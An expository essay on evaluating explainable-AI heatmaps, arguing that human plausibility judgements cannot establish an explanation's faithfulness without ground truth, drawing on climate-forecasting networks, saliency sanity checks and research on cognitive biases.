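# Why human judgement alone cannot establish the quality of an AI explanation when no ground truth exists

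## Explanations of AI models and what would make one correct

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain in human terms how a trained model gets from its inputs to its output. Engineers use its methods to look for faults in a model. Scientists also train models on natural phenomena they do not fully understand, then use these methods hoping to find out what patterns the models learned. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) lists neuroscience, biochemistry, medicine, economics and the earth sciences among the fields where researchers now do this. A common way to judge the resulting explanation is to check whether it makes sense to a person. This test is problematic when nobody knows the right explanation, and assessing how problematic it is requires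 first defining what would make an explanation right.

### From a map of the sea to a heatmap

*Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes, 2021) uses the illustrative problem of a network that predicts one region's climate from a map of sea surface temperatures. Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff had already built a real network of this kind in *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences* (2019). They divided the ocean north of 20°S into cells one degree wide and, for each cell, gave the network the number of degrees the water was above or below its average temperature. Each of those numbers is an *input*, or *feature*. The *target*, which is what the network has to predict, was whether the air at a spot along the west coast of North America would be warmer or colder than average over a window from 30 to 90 days later.

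A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly compares the network's output with the real outcome and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The result is a function f that turns a map x = (x₁, …, x_q) into a prediction f(x) of the real outcome y. This network was right 67% of the time, whereas guessing would be right about half the time.

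In a simple statistical model, a reader can interpret each number. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a straight line that predicts students' maths grades from their Portuguese grades. Its slope is 0.77, so the predicted maths grade is 0.77 points higher for each additional point in Portuguese. A single weight in a neural network cannot be interpreted this way, because its effect depends on all the other weights.

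So Toms and colleagues used a *post hoc explanation*, one that a separate method produces after training. Their method, layerwise relevance propagation, starts from the network's output score for, say, "warmer" and divides it among the units in the layer before, roughly in proportion to how much each one added to it. The method repeats this backwards, layer by layer, until it has divided the whole score among the cells of the map. Their version follows only the contributions that raised the score. Each cell then has a number for its importance, which makes this a *feature attribution*, and colouring the cells by those numbers gives a *heatmap*. The bright areas lay in the tropical Pacific and the North Pacific. Earlier studies had identified both as sources of predictability for that coast, and Toms and colleagues took the agreement as a good sign. They had deliberately chosen well-studied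 patterns, to see whether the method recovered what climate scientists already knew before anyone applied it to unknown patterns.

The ocean and the atmosphere are the *phenomenon*, the real process that the temperature records sample. The network is a model of that phenomenon, and the heatmap is an account of the network. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation as a presentation of the reasoning, functioning or behaviour of a machine learning model in terms that people can understand. Under this definition, the heatmap explains the network rather than the weather. Oh and Jin describe a chain in which the explanation approximates the model and the model approximates the phenomenon, so the heatmap is one step further from the world than the forecast is. They also argue that perfecting both links would still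 not reveal how the phenomenon works.

### What "correct" could mean

In *CNN-based forecasting of early winter NAO using sea surface temperature*, Provenzano, Gastineau and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the North Atlantic Oscillation from sea temperature maps of the preceding three months. The oscillation is a seesaw in air pressure that shapes much of Europe's winter weather. Their heatmaps were bright over the tropical Pacific and the North Atlantic, which fitted earlier work. The Indian Ocean stayed mostly dark, except off Sumatra, even though recent research suggests that it makes a dominant contribution. Whether the heatmaps are wrong depends on what one takes "the Indian Ocean plays little part" to claim, and each possible claim needs its own *ground truth*, an independently known right answer to check it against.

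| What the claim is about | What "the Indian Ocean plays little part" means | Ground truth that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's computation | Changing the Indian Ocean cells hardly changes the network's output | What the network does with altered maps |
| Association in the data | Someone who has the rest of the map learns little more about the oscillation from the Indian Ocean | The true statistical relation, of which the records are only a sample |
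| Causes in the world | Warming or cooling the Indian Ocean would hardly move the oscillation | The result of doing so |

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) make such claims exact by defining when a feature j does not matter. For the model, this means that some function g of the other inputs satisfies f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) for every x. For association, it means that the outcome Y is statistically independent of Xⱼ given the other features. For causes, it means that P(Y | do(Xⱼ = a)) = P(Y | do(Xⱼ = b)) for all values a and b, where "do" means setting the feature to that value rather than observing it. They also define association without regard to the other features, which can give a different answer. For example, if Y records whether two fair coins landed differently, the result of one coin gives no information about Y by itself but determines Y once the other result is known.

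The answers sometimes coincide. If researchers assigned a feature's values at random, as in a drug trial, the feature would be associated with the outcome exactly when it had a causal effect. If the model computed the same function that determines the outcome from the inputs, with no noise and no input duplicating another, then under some technical conditions the features the model ignores would be exactly those that add no information. Sea temperatures fit neither case, because nobody sets them at random, neighbouring cells hold nearly the same value, and the oscillation arises mainly from the atmosphere's internal motion.

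The dark Indian Ocean can be interpreted in several ways, and inspecting the heatmap more closely will not show which is right. The network may ignore the region, perhaps for lack of examples. Provenzano and colleagues, trying to explain a missed forecast in the winter of 2019, suspect that strong Indian Ocean events were too rare in the training data. The heatmap may not accurately show what the network uses. The network may get much the same information from the Pacific. Or the earlier research may overstate the Indian Ocean's role.

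People want explanations to answer different questions, depending on their purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the choice in its title with credit risk and biology. Someone refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model did, even if the model is foolish, while a biologist wants to learn about the biology. Freiesleben and colleagues similarly distinguish an auditor, who distrusts the model and can check it against facts or norms, from a scientist, who wants to learn from it. The scientist is less able to spot a bad explanation, because she would need to check it against the knowledge she hopes to get from the model.

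Even the question about the model's computation is incomplete without a baseline, the reference point against which an attribution explains the model's output. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reviews an earlier experiment with a network that estimates the planet's average temperature from a map of local temperatures. With a baseline of zero degrees, the heatmap highlights the tropics and subtropics in general. With the average of 1850 to 1880, it highlights land and mid-latitude oceans, and with 2025, a nearby year, it highlights hardly anything. All three comparisons make physical sense, so a ground truth for which regions mattered has to specify the baseline.

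### Forecasts have outcomes, explanations mostly do not

A forecast of the winter oscillation can be checked against what happens that winter. Provenzano and colleagues left out each year from 1940 to 2023 in turn, trained the network on the rest and predicted the missing year. Over the years they scored, the predictions had a correlation of 0.50 with the observed values, against 0.44 for a purely linear version of the network. This check has weaknesses. They estimate that the 84 years provide only about 118 independent samples, and they call the scores upper bounds because they also used the missing year in deciding when to stop training. Still, every prediction can be compared with an observed value. The heatmap cannot be checked this way, because no instrument has recorded how much the Indian Ocean contributed to the oscillation in December 1994.

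Narrow questions about the model are easy to answer, since all 262,225 of the network's trainable numbers are stored on a computer and anyone can feed it any map they like. A researcher can alter the Indian Ocean in a particular way and see whether the output changes. But a heatmap reduces a vast number of such possible experiments to one number per cell, and there is no single agreed way to do this. For example, deleting the Indian Ocean requires filling it with other values, and Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, warn that the replacement can produce an input unlike those the model knows from training. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) accordingly treats all tests of an explanation's truth to the model as proxies, each with its own assumptions. *Navigating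 Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) addresses the problem that such tests rank the same explanations differently. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by inventing a task whose answer they know, as Mamalakis and colleagues did with artificial sea temperatures.

The causal answer is harder to establish because nobody can warm the Indian Ocean by a degree to see what happens in Europe. The oscillation and the Atlantic also influence each other. Scientists understand the oscillation's effect on Atlantic temperatures better than the reverse effect, which they believe is weak and nonlinear. To get around this problem, Provenzano and colleagues used only sea temperatures from earlier months. This ensures that the sea temperatures precede the atmospheric changes, but it cannot rule out a third factor driving both. Researchers can run the warming experiment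 in climate simulations, but the simulations often fail to reproduce this link in early winter, so they are a poor standard for checking explanations.

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when a network predicts a disease from brain scans, since they can disturb a healthy person's brain only in some places and imprecisely. Geneticists have better tools, because they can turn down one gene at a time in living cells and record how the activity of the others changes. But Raskutti and colleagues point out that disturbing any gene affects the cell's activity, so a model can score well without having learned anything about particular genes. And when turning down one gene lowers the activity of another, the effect may have passed through a third, which matters a great deal to someone looking for a drug target. These experiments settle some causal questions, but nobody has a complete causal map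 against which to check a whole explanation. Attribution methods do not supply the missing causal knowledge. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most of them compute associations, which have a causal meaning only under assumptions that people rarely state.

### The photograph of a cat

The difficulty is easier to miss with photographs. If a network is given a picture of a cat and the heatmap is bright over the ears and nose, most people will accept the explanation, because they know what a cat looks like and so think they know what the network should have looked at. But they know only what makes the animal a cat, or perhaps how they recognise one themselves. Mamalakis and colleagues use this case to argue that an explanation can make sense to a person without showing what the network based its decision on. If most of the cats in the training photographs sat on sofas,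 a network could do very well by detecting sofas. Perfect accuracy would not rule this out. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that a model can classify a whole data set correctly without having learned the features its designers intended.

Some researchers still use people's knowledge to score explanations. For HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, annotators highlighted the words that justified their own verdict on each post, and a program can then measure how closely an explanation matches those highlights. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls the highlighted words "ground-truth explanations" but discusses them as a way to measure how sensible an explanation seems to people, which is the accurate description. A poor match could mean either that the explanation misreports the model or that the model relies on other words, and Nauta and colleagues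 note that visual inspection cannot distinguish the two. The highlights are good evidence of where people see hatefulness. Nobody could make even this kind of annotation with much confidence for a map of sea temperatures.

### Plausible, faithful, useful

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 definitions of plausibility and faithfulness. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, which in practice includes how well it fits what they already believe. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it describes what the model does, and it comes in degrees. (Nauta and colleagues call these "coherence" and "correctness", respectively.) *Usefulness* is how much an explanation improves what a person can do, such as catching the model's errors, and it varies between users. Higgs and colleagues mention a forecaster who needs to know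 what caused one odd prediction and a developer who needs to know whether the model behaves sensibly across all conditions. An explanation that correctly answers one of them may not help the other.

An explanation can be plausible, faithful or useful without being either of the other two. If the network relies on the sofa, a heatmap highlighting the cat's ears is plausible but neither faithful nor useful. A printout of every multiplication the network performed would be perfectly faithful, but nobody would find it convincing or useful. A faulty heatmap might break up into speckle whenever the sea looks unlike anything in the training records. The speckle looks like nonsense and is wrong about which cells mattered, but it is useful because a forecaster who learns to distrust the network on those days will make fewer mistakes.

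Some researchers link faithfulness to usefulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which deals with language models' explanations of their own answers, starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. To test this, an observer guesses how the model will answer a slightly different question, with and without the explanation. The test is attractive because each guess is either right or wrong, but it is still a proxy for faithfulness. The printout of the model's multiplications would fail the test with any human observer, even though it is accurate.

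### Whose judgement, and of what

People can help evaluate an explanation in different ways. In the easiest, the researcher who made the explanation looks at some heatmaps and reports that they make sense, already knowing which result she hopes for. If she shows only a few heatmaps and picked them herself, this is *anecdotal evidence*.

Asking outside experts removes that conflict of interest. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, distinguish experts who mark the important inputs beforehand from experts who judge the finished explanations. Judgements of finished explanations are often *subjective ratings*, in which people report their satisfaction, trust or sense of understanding. Ratings from ten climate scientists who do not know which method produced a heatmap are better evidence of its plausibility than one hopeful author's opinion, but they are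 still only evidence of plausibility. The scientists' knowledge of the ocean may well help them judge whether the heatmap fits the phenomenon, but it does not show them what the network computed.

An experiment can instead measure what people do. Haufe and colleagues describe a design that compares how well people perform a task with the model's prediction and its explanation, with the prediction only, and with no help, and that also scores the model by itself. Following a scheme by Doshi-Velez and Kim, Nauta and colleagues separate studies of domain experts doing their real work from studies of lay people doing a simplified version of it. Both kinds of study can score people's performance rather than their opinions of the explanation. If forecasters who see the heatmap catch more of the network's bad forecasts than forecasters who do not, the heatmap is useful to them, and experimenters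 can establish this using only the weather records. The objection that nobody knows the right explanation therefore applies much less to this kind of experiment than to inspection and ratings, as long as nobody treats the improvement as proof that the heatmap was faithful to the network or had found a cause in the ocean.

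## Why a few convincing examples prove little

The quickest way for researchers to persuade readers that a new explanation method works is with a figure. It might show six photographs beside their heatmaps, with the bright areas falling on a bird, a dog or a tumour. Hand-picked examples like these are anecdotal evidence, which Nauta and colleagues describe as passing a first test, looking right on its face. The figure is harmless as an illustration, but many papers contain no other test.

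### How many studies stop there

Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these papers, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, though that share was falling. Another 58% measured at least one property of the explanations, but 73 papers measured only one, often plausibility.

The practice is more common in fields that borrow these methods. *Opening the Black-Box* (Höhl, Obadic and colleagues, 2024) reviewed about six years of work in remote sensing, the study of the Earth from satellites and aircraft, and found that over 90% of the studies evaluated their explanations only anecdotally. *Performance Analysis of Explainable Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT Networks* (2026) covers 129 studies of software that detects attacks on networks of connected devices. In 117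 of them (about 91%), the researchers looked at the explanations and asserted which features mattered, while five studies used rigorous measures.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 387 studies indexed up to July 2026. In 280 of them (72.4%), the reviewers found an explanation but no evaluation of it, and only 17 (4.4%) reported an evaluation. The reviewers worked mainly from titles, abstracts and keywords, so they probably missed some evaluations described only in the full papers.

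People who develop explanation methods seem to test them more than people who apply them. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. That percentage counts only claims and does not show how many of the other papers relied on examples alone, so it cannot directly update the one-in-three figure.

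### Picking the pictures

Suppose a useless method, whose heatmaps have nothing to do with the network, produces a sensible-looking heatmap 10% of the time by luck. On 200 test images, it will produce about 20 of them, more than enough for a figure that shows six. A good method that produces sensible-looking heatmaps 90% of the time will produce about 180. A researcher could pick six sensible-looking heatmaps from either method, so readers can learn almost nothing from the figure about which one she used.

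Now suppose she draws six images at random and prints all six heatmaps. The probability that they all look sensible is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, if the method is good, and 0.1⁶, or one in a million, if it is useless. The same six pictures can therefore be worthless or strong evidence, depending on how she chose them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that people can cherry-pick without intending to. She might, for example, leave out a confusing heatmap because it makes a poor illustration.

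Researchers also choose the method and its settings, such as the baseline. Leavitt and Morcos call such choices "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning the many decisions in an analysis that can bias its result. If someone tries five methods with four settings each on a single image, and each of the 20 heatmaps has an independent 10% chance of looking sensible, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Real heatmaps of the same image resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower. But Nauta and colleagues cite a warning that simple parameter changes can generate thousands of different explanations, which gives researchers many more to choose from.

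Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners why they chose their explanation method, allowing several reasons each. The most common reason was ease of implementation or good documentation (53%), followed by popularity (47%), while 29% mentioned rigorous research backing. Höhl and colleagues found that numerous remote sensing papers gave no reason for their choice. These findings don't prove that anyone tried several methods and picked the one with the most appealing heatmap, but readers cannot rule this out when a paper doesn't report which other methods its authors tried.

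### Seeing what one expects

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's expectations and disregard the rest. A climate scientist who expects the tropical Pacific to matter will notice a bright patch there on a heatmap, and may pass over an equally bright patch south of Greenland. Leavitt and Morcos compare this kind of inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people interpret inkblots. Looking at more heatmaps does not help, because the scientist brings the same expectation to each.

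It is also unclear what she would accept as a failure. If a heatmap highlights the cat's ears, the method seems to work. If it highlights the sofa, she may decide that the method has revealed that the network relies on the sofa to recognise cats, and she may be right. Because she never said which result would count against the method, both count in its favour and it could not have failed. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 23.5% of respondents said that they had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it because of what they expected.

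### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, set up an experiment that an explanation method could fail. They replaced a network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what the network has learned. A saliency map (a heatmap over an image) that reflects that learning should then change a great deal.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" took Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and randomised its weights in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back towards the input. After each stage, it compared new heatmaps for the same photographs with the originals, both by eye and numerically. The main numerical measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two heatmaps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The paper also randomised each layer on its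 own, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

| Method | How it scores a pixel | Result of scrambling the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | By how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly | Heatmap changed |
| Grad-CAM | By a similar calculation at a late layer of the network, which gives a coarser map | Heatmap changed |
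| Guided Backpropagation | Like the gradient, but dropping negative values on the way back through the network | Heatmap stayed the same |
| Guided Grad-CAM | By multiplying the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation scores | Heatmap stayed the same |
| Gradient × input and integrated gradients | By multiplying the pixel's value, or its difference from a baseline, by a gradient or an average of gradients | Heatmap looked similar, but its positive and negative scores no longer matched |

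One of the photographs showed a junco, a small bird. Guided Backpropagation produced the same heatmap for it even after the researchers had randomised every layer of the network. Someone who saw only that heatmap could reasonably conclude that the network had recognised the bird, when it could no longer recognise anything. The bird also remained visible in the integrated gradients heatmap after several stages of randomisation. The rank correlation with the original heatmap fell to zero almost at once when it included plus and minus signs, but an observer looking at the brightness of the pixels would have missed this.

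In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained new networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer. The researchers note that if an explanation of a diagnosis from a CT scan stayed the same after the diagnoses were assigned at random, it could not have explained how scans relate to diagnoses.

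They then compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in an image and uses no trained model at all. The results looked strikingly similar to those of Guided Backpropagation and its variants. To see why, they analysed a tiny network that slides a filter of 3 × 3 weights across the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient of its output l at pixel (i, j) is

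∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ wₖₘ, with k and m each running from −1 to 1,

where w is a filter weight and a is 1 if the filter gave a positive result at that position and 0 otherwise. Across a uniform patch of sky, the pattern of ones and zeros is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At the edge of a wing the pattern changes, and an outline appears even if the weights are random. Gradient × input has a simpler problem: the image itself shows through the multiplication.

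This is worse than the useless method in the calculation above, which looked sensible only 10% of the time. An edge detector will outline the bird in nearly every clear photograph, so choosing photographs at random would not expose it. However, Adebayo and colleagues did not ask volunteers to judge the heatmaps. They based their claims about observers on their own inspection and on similarity scores, which only approximate human perception.

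### What became of the test

Scrambling has since become a standard check. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends it to networks that locate objects in a scene, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer type of image network. The heatmaps in the 2025 study changed considerably, which the paper interprets as a sign that they highlight "what the model sees". The test cannot establish this, because sensitivity to the weights is, as Nauta and colleagues put it, "necessary but not sufficient" for faithfulness. A method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would also pass. Höhl and colleagues describe a remote sensing study in which Grad-CAM responded to scrambled weights and labels but had low faithfulness on other measures. Nauta and colleagues also recommend scrambling several times, in case two heatmaps are similar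 by chance.

A failed test also needs careful interpretation, because the result depends on the measure of similarity and on the image. Integrated gradients does badly if one compares only the strength of the scores and much better if one includes their signs. When a white digit sits on a black background whose pixels have the value zero, gradient × input gives every background pixel a score of zero, so two networks that had learned quite different things would still produce heatmaps in the shape of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues presented their tests as a step towards more rigorous evaluation rather than a verdict on existing methods. The most secure result is for Guided Backpropagation, whose heatmaps hardly depended on the weights.

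### Saying beforehand what would count as failure

Leavitt and Morcos concluded from this episode that a claim about a network should be *falsifiable*, meaning that some possible result would show it to be false. Their example concerns neurons (a network's small computing units) that respond mainly to one feature, such as curves. The claim that these neurons are "the foundation" of how networks function is too vague to test. The claim that such neurons exist is falsifiable, but finding some would not show that the network needs them. A better hypothesis is that switching them off will reduce the network's accuracy.

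Leavitt and Morcos's strongest version of the hypothesis predicts that switching off curve neurons will reduce accuracy on round objects, and that switching off more selective neurons will reduce it more. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network represents curves by combinations of neurons, in which case removing a combination should do more damage than removing single neurons. Testing these predictions matters because intuition had already misled people about selective neurons. In other experiments, Leavitt and Morcos discouraged neurons from specialising in particular classes of object during training, and the networks worked about as well or better.

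A similar claim about the sea temperature heatmap might be that replacing the values in the bright part of the Pacific will worsen the forecasts more than replacing those in an equally large dark area. The replacement values could cause problems of their own, but the forecasts could prove the claim wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that current work that intervenes on a network's internal parts comes closer to this standard, with weakly to moderately falsifiable hypotheses. This work still often lacks stable parts to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for success.

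### What examples are good for

Examples can still be useful. Leavitt and Morcos regard intuition as an essential first step and want researchers to turn it into hypotheses. *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience* (2026) accepts that a plausible heatmap can help diagnose a model, but cites the scrambling experiments as a reason not to treat the heatmap as faithful.

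Höhl and colleagues describe a case where this worked. Beker and colleagues had trained a network on simulated data to detect ground deformation caused by volcanoes. When they produced Grad-CAM heatmaps for real data, they noticed that the network was mistaking certain patterns for deformation, and that the simulations lacked those patterns. They trained the network further on a mixture of simulated and real data that included the patterns, and its predictions improved. The improvement supported their diagnosis, although even an unfaithful heatmap could have prompted a good guess.

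Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the success of deep learning, where methods worked long before there was a theory of why, does not justify a looser approach to explanation research. Deep learning researchers could see their models' predictions getting more accurate, whereas explanation research has no equally clear measure of progress. Trial and error works well when failures are visible, and a handful of chosen heatmaps cannot guarantee that they will be.

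Examples are stronger evidence when they count against a method. If someone claims that a method's heatmaps always depend on what the network has learned, one heatmap that stays the same after every learned weight is scrambled refutes the claim, however many good examples support it. A strange-looking heatmap is a much weaker counterexample, because the network itself may work in a strange way. Adebayo and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by scrambling the network themselves, so they knew that nothing it had learned remained. If the claim is only that a method usually works, a single failure cannot refute it, and someone has to count how often the method fails.

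## The argument against relying on experts' judgement alone

A researcher can avoid cherry-picking by fixing the explanation method and its settings in advance, drawing heatmaps at random and handing them to climate scientists who have no stake in the result. The climate scientists still do not know the right explanation. Several researchers have argued that expert judgement is then too weak to validate an explanation by itself. Put together, their reasons make an argument with four premises:

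1. Without ground truth, a judge can compare an explanation only with what she already believes or with her sense of what is convincing.
2. In research meant to discover something, those beliefs are incomplete or wrong exactly where the model might teach something.
3. A faithful explanation can look wrong, and an unfaithful one can look right.
4. Feeling that one understands does not separate the good explanations from the bad ones.

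Therefore judgement alone cannot establish that an explanation is correct, whether it is about the model or the phenomenon. Each premise faces a serious objection, and the objections limit how much the argument proves.

### What a judge can compare an explanation with

Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, compare an explanation method to a telescope or an MRI scanner because it is meant to reveal something hidden, in this case the model's decision process. That process is the ground truth for a faithful explanation, but it is hard to access, so researchers often substitute the explanation a person would give. A similar substitution works when training a network to recognise cats, since the aim there is to reproduce people's answers. It fails for explanations because a network can reach the same answer as a person through a different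 process.

The problem is clearer if one writes down what goes into each score. Let e be a heatmap, h the regions an expert would have marked, and f the network. Then

plausibility = P(e, h) and faithfulness = F(e, f).

Plausibility is scored without using the network. If someone secretly replaced the network with a different one and kept the old heatmap, the heatmap's plausibility would stay the same, but its faithfulness could fall sharply. In a similar test, Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's weights, and Guided Backpropagation still produced the same picture of a bird.

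Jin and colleagues conclude that plausibility and faithfulness are statistically independent once the explanation is fixed. This conclusion is too strong if the expert and the network have learned from the same world. An expert who knows the ocean well can guess better than chance what an accurate forecasting network relies on. How much better depends on her knowledge, which is weakest in the research where people most want explanations.

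One might reply that if ten experts independently accept an explanation, their agreement seems to count for more than any one expert's beliefs. Scientists have relied on convergence before. *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (Trout, 2002) quotes the physicist Jean Perrin, who argued in 1913 that molecules almost certainly exist because measurements based on widely different phenomena gave the same numbers. If there were no molecules, that agreement would be an extraordinary coincidence.

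Ten climate scientists looking at one heatmap are all judging the output of a single method, whereas each of Perrin's methods measured nature separately. The scientists also learned about the ocean from many of the same papers, so if those papers are wrong about the Indian Ocean, the scientists will probably be wrong together. Their agreement is evidence to the extent that their mistakes are unrelated, and counting how many of them agree cannot show whether that is so.

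### Where experts' beliefs run out

An expert can mistakenly accept an incorrect explanation or reject a correct one. Haufe and colleagues point out that a model may use complex patterns in the data that nobody yet knows about, and an expert may then reject an accurate explanation of them. This is a particular problem when scientists explain a network because it might have discovered something new, since an accurate explanation of the discovery would look unfamiliar.

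In *Statistics and explainability*, Ghidini (2024) describes a "vicious cycle" in which researchers call explanations inadequate or incorrect only because they do not match human expectations. The mismatch may be the most useful part of an explanation, since it can reveal that the model represents the data differently than people do. An expert who discards every surprising explanation will miss these differences.

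Expertise does not necessarily help, because judgements of plausibility depend on the theory a person starts with. Trout gives the example of the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, who argued that if the earth were not in the middle of the universe, the regular lengthening and shortening of the days would break down. Ptolemy was among the best-informed people of his time, but he judged the alternatives against a false background belief that more training in the same astronomy would not have corrected.

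Haufe and colleagues add that wrong beliefs can reinforce themselves. Suppose a method keeps highlighting a suppressor variable, an input that only helps the network cancel noise. A scientist may conclude that this input carries information about the disease she is studying. She will then be readier to accept the next explanation that highlights it, because that explanation matches what she believes.

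Experts do, however, know partial constraints on phenomena that nobody has explained yet, such as the conservation of energy or the sign of an effect (whether warmer water makes a certain pattern of winds stronger or weaker). An account of winter weather that needs energy to appear from nowhere is wrong even if nobody knows the right account. The second premise is therefore false as a universal claim, because some expert beliefs remain reliable exactly where the model might teach something new.

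Physical constraints are much better at ruling explanations out than at confirming them, because many false accounts of the weather also conserve energy. They also apply directly only to the phenomenon, not to the network. A network can learn something physically impossible, and a physically impossible explanation may then be an accurate description of it. The expert can tell that something is wrong, but not whether the error is in the network or the explanation.

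### Blaming the model or the explainer

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) discuss this ambiguity in *Explaining Explanations* for systems designed to explain themselves, where anyone who judges the explanation unavoidably judges the system too. They add that an unfaithful explanation can sound reasonable even when the system uses unreasonable rules.

Jin and colleagues give an example much like the cats on sofas: a network that tells bees from flies by the flower the insect is sitting on. A faithful heatmap will highlight the flower and look wrong. A caption naming the flower makes the network's decision much easier to understand, but the flower is still a poor reason for calling the insect a bee. People can therefore understand an explanation without finding its reasons plausible.

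In the bee example, people know that the flower is an accident of how someone collected the photographs. In a new field, even an expert who somehow knew that the heatmap was faithful would still have to work out whether the network had exploited an accident of the data or found a real pattern, and both would look equally strange to her.

Choosing whichever explanation method produces the most human-looking heatmaps for an already trained network leaves the network's reasoning unchanged, whereas training the network until a fixed method produces such heatmaps may teach it better features. Jin and colleagues argue that choosing methods this way also makes explanations more convincing when the network is wrong, and they call the results "misleading explanations". Gilpin and colleagues cite a similar warning from Herman, who argued that human evaluation favours simple descriptions and can lead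 researchers to build persuasive systems rather than transparent ones.

A defender of expert judgement could answer that an accurate network must have learned something real, so a faithful explanation of it should tend to match what experts know. A match would then be some evidence of faithfulness. This is partly right, which is why the third premise is only that appearances *can* mislead. Jin and colleagues note that people rely on a similar link in conversation, where a plausible reason is usually a sign that the conclusion is true.

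Developers have mostly not built this link into explanation methods. In earlier work on two medical imaging tasks, members of the same group found no statistically significant difference in plausibility between explanations of right and wrong predictions. This evidence is indirect because it concerns whether the predictions were right, not whether the explanations were faithful. Still, it weakens the case for trusting a plausible heatmap as one would trust a colleague who sounds sensible.

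### The feeling of understanding

A judge's sense of understanding may not distinguish a correct explanation from an incorrect one. Trout argues that scientists and laypeople both treat this sense as a sign that an explanation is good, and that it also leads them to stop looking for a better one. He attributes much of this sense to two well-known biases.

The first problem is hindsight bias. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao, and afterwards asked them to recall their estimates. People tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. After three to six months, 84% of them showed the bias. A climate scientist who sees an AI explanation highlight the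 sea off Sumatra may similarly feel that she would have predicted it.

The other bias is overconfidence. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people to choose the most frequent cause of death in the United States and to give the odds that they were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right about 99% of the time, but they were right only 73% of the time. Even at odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right only 85% to 90% of the time. Other researchers have found overconfidence among physicists, economists and demographers reasoning about their own subjects.

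However, these experiments concern forecasts and facts, not explanations. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, criticises Trout for this and adds that other researchers have disputed the methods behind the general claim of overconfidence. He finds firmer support in experiments by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil, which directly measured people's confidence in their explanations.

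*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated their understanding of how 48 things work, such as a zipper and a can opener. Then they wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, answered a question that required real understanding of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

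Participants rated their understanding of the mechanisms lower after trying to explain them. They had overestimated how well they understood them, which is now called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. The overestimate was smaller for facts such as national capitals, for the plots of films and for procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies found the illusion in expert adults as well as novices. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also lowers people's ratings, so part of the fall may be a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap.

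One of the causes Rozenblit and Keil suggested seems especially relevant to heatmaps. People confuse what they can work out while looking at an object with what they already know. A heatmap stays on the screen while the scientist thinks about it, so she may mistake seeing where it is bright for knowing why the network responds to that region.

Ylikoski thinks scientists are in a worse position than the participants, who could read the right answer at the end of the experiment. Scientists working on an unsolved problem have nothing to compare their explanation with. Journals also give detailed instructions for presenting data and methods but none for presenting explanations. He offers these points as hypotheses about scientists, not as measurements.

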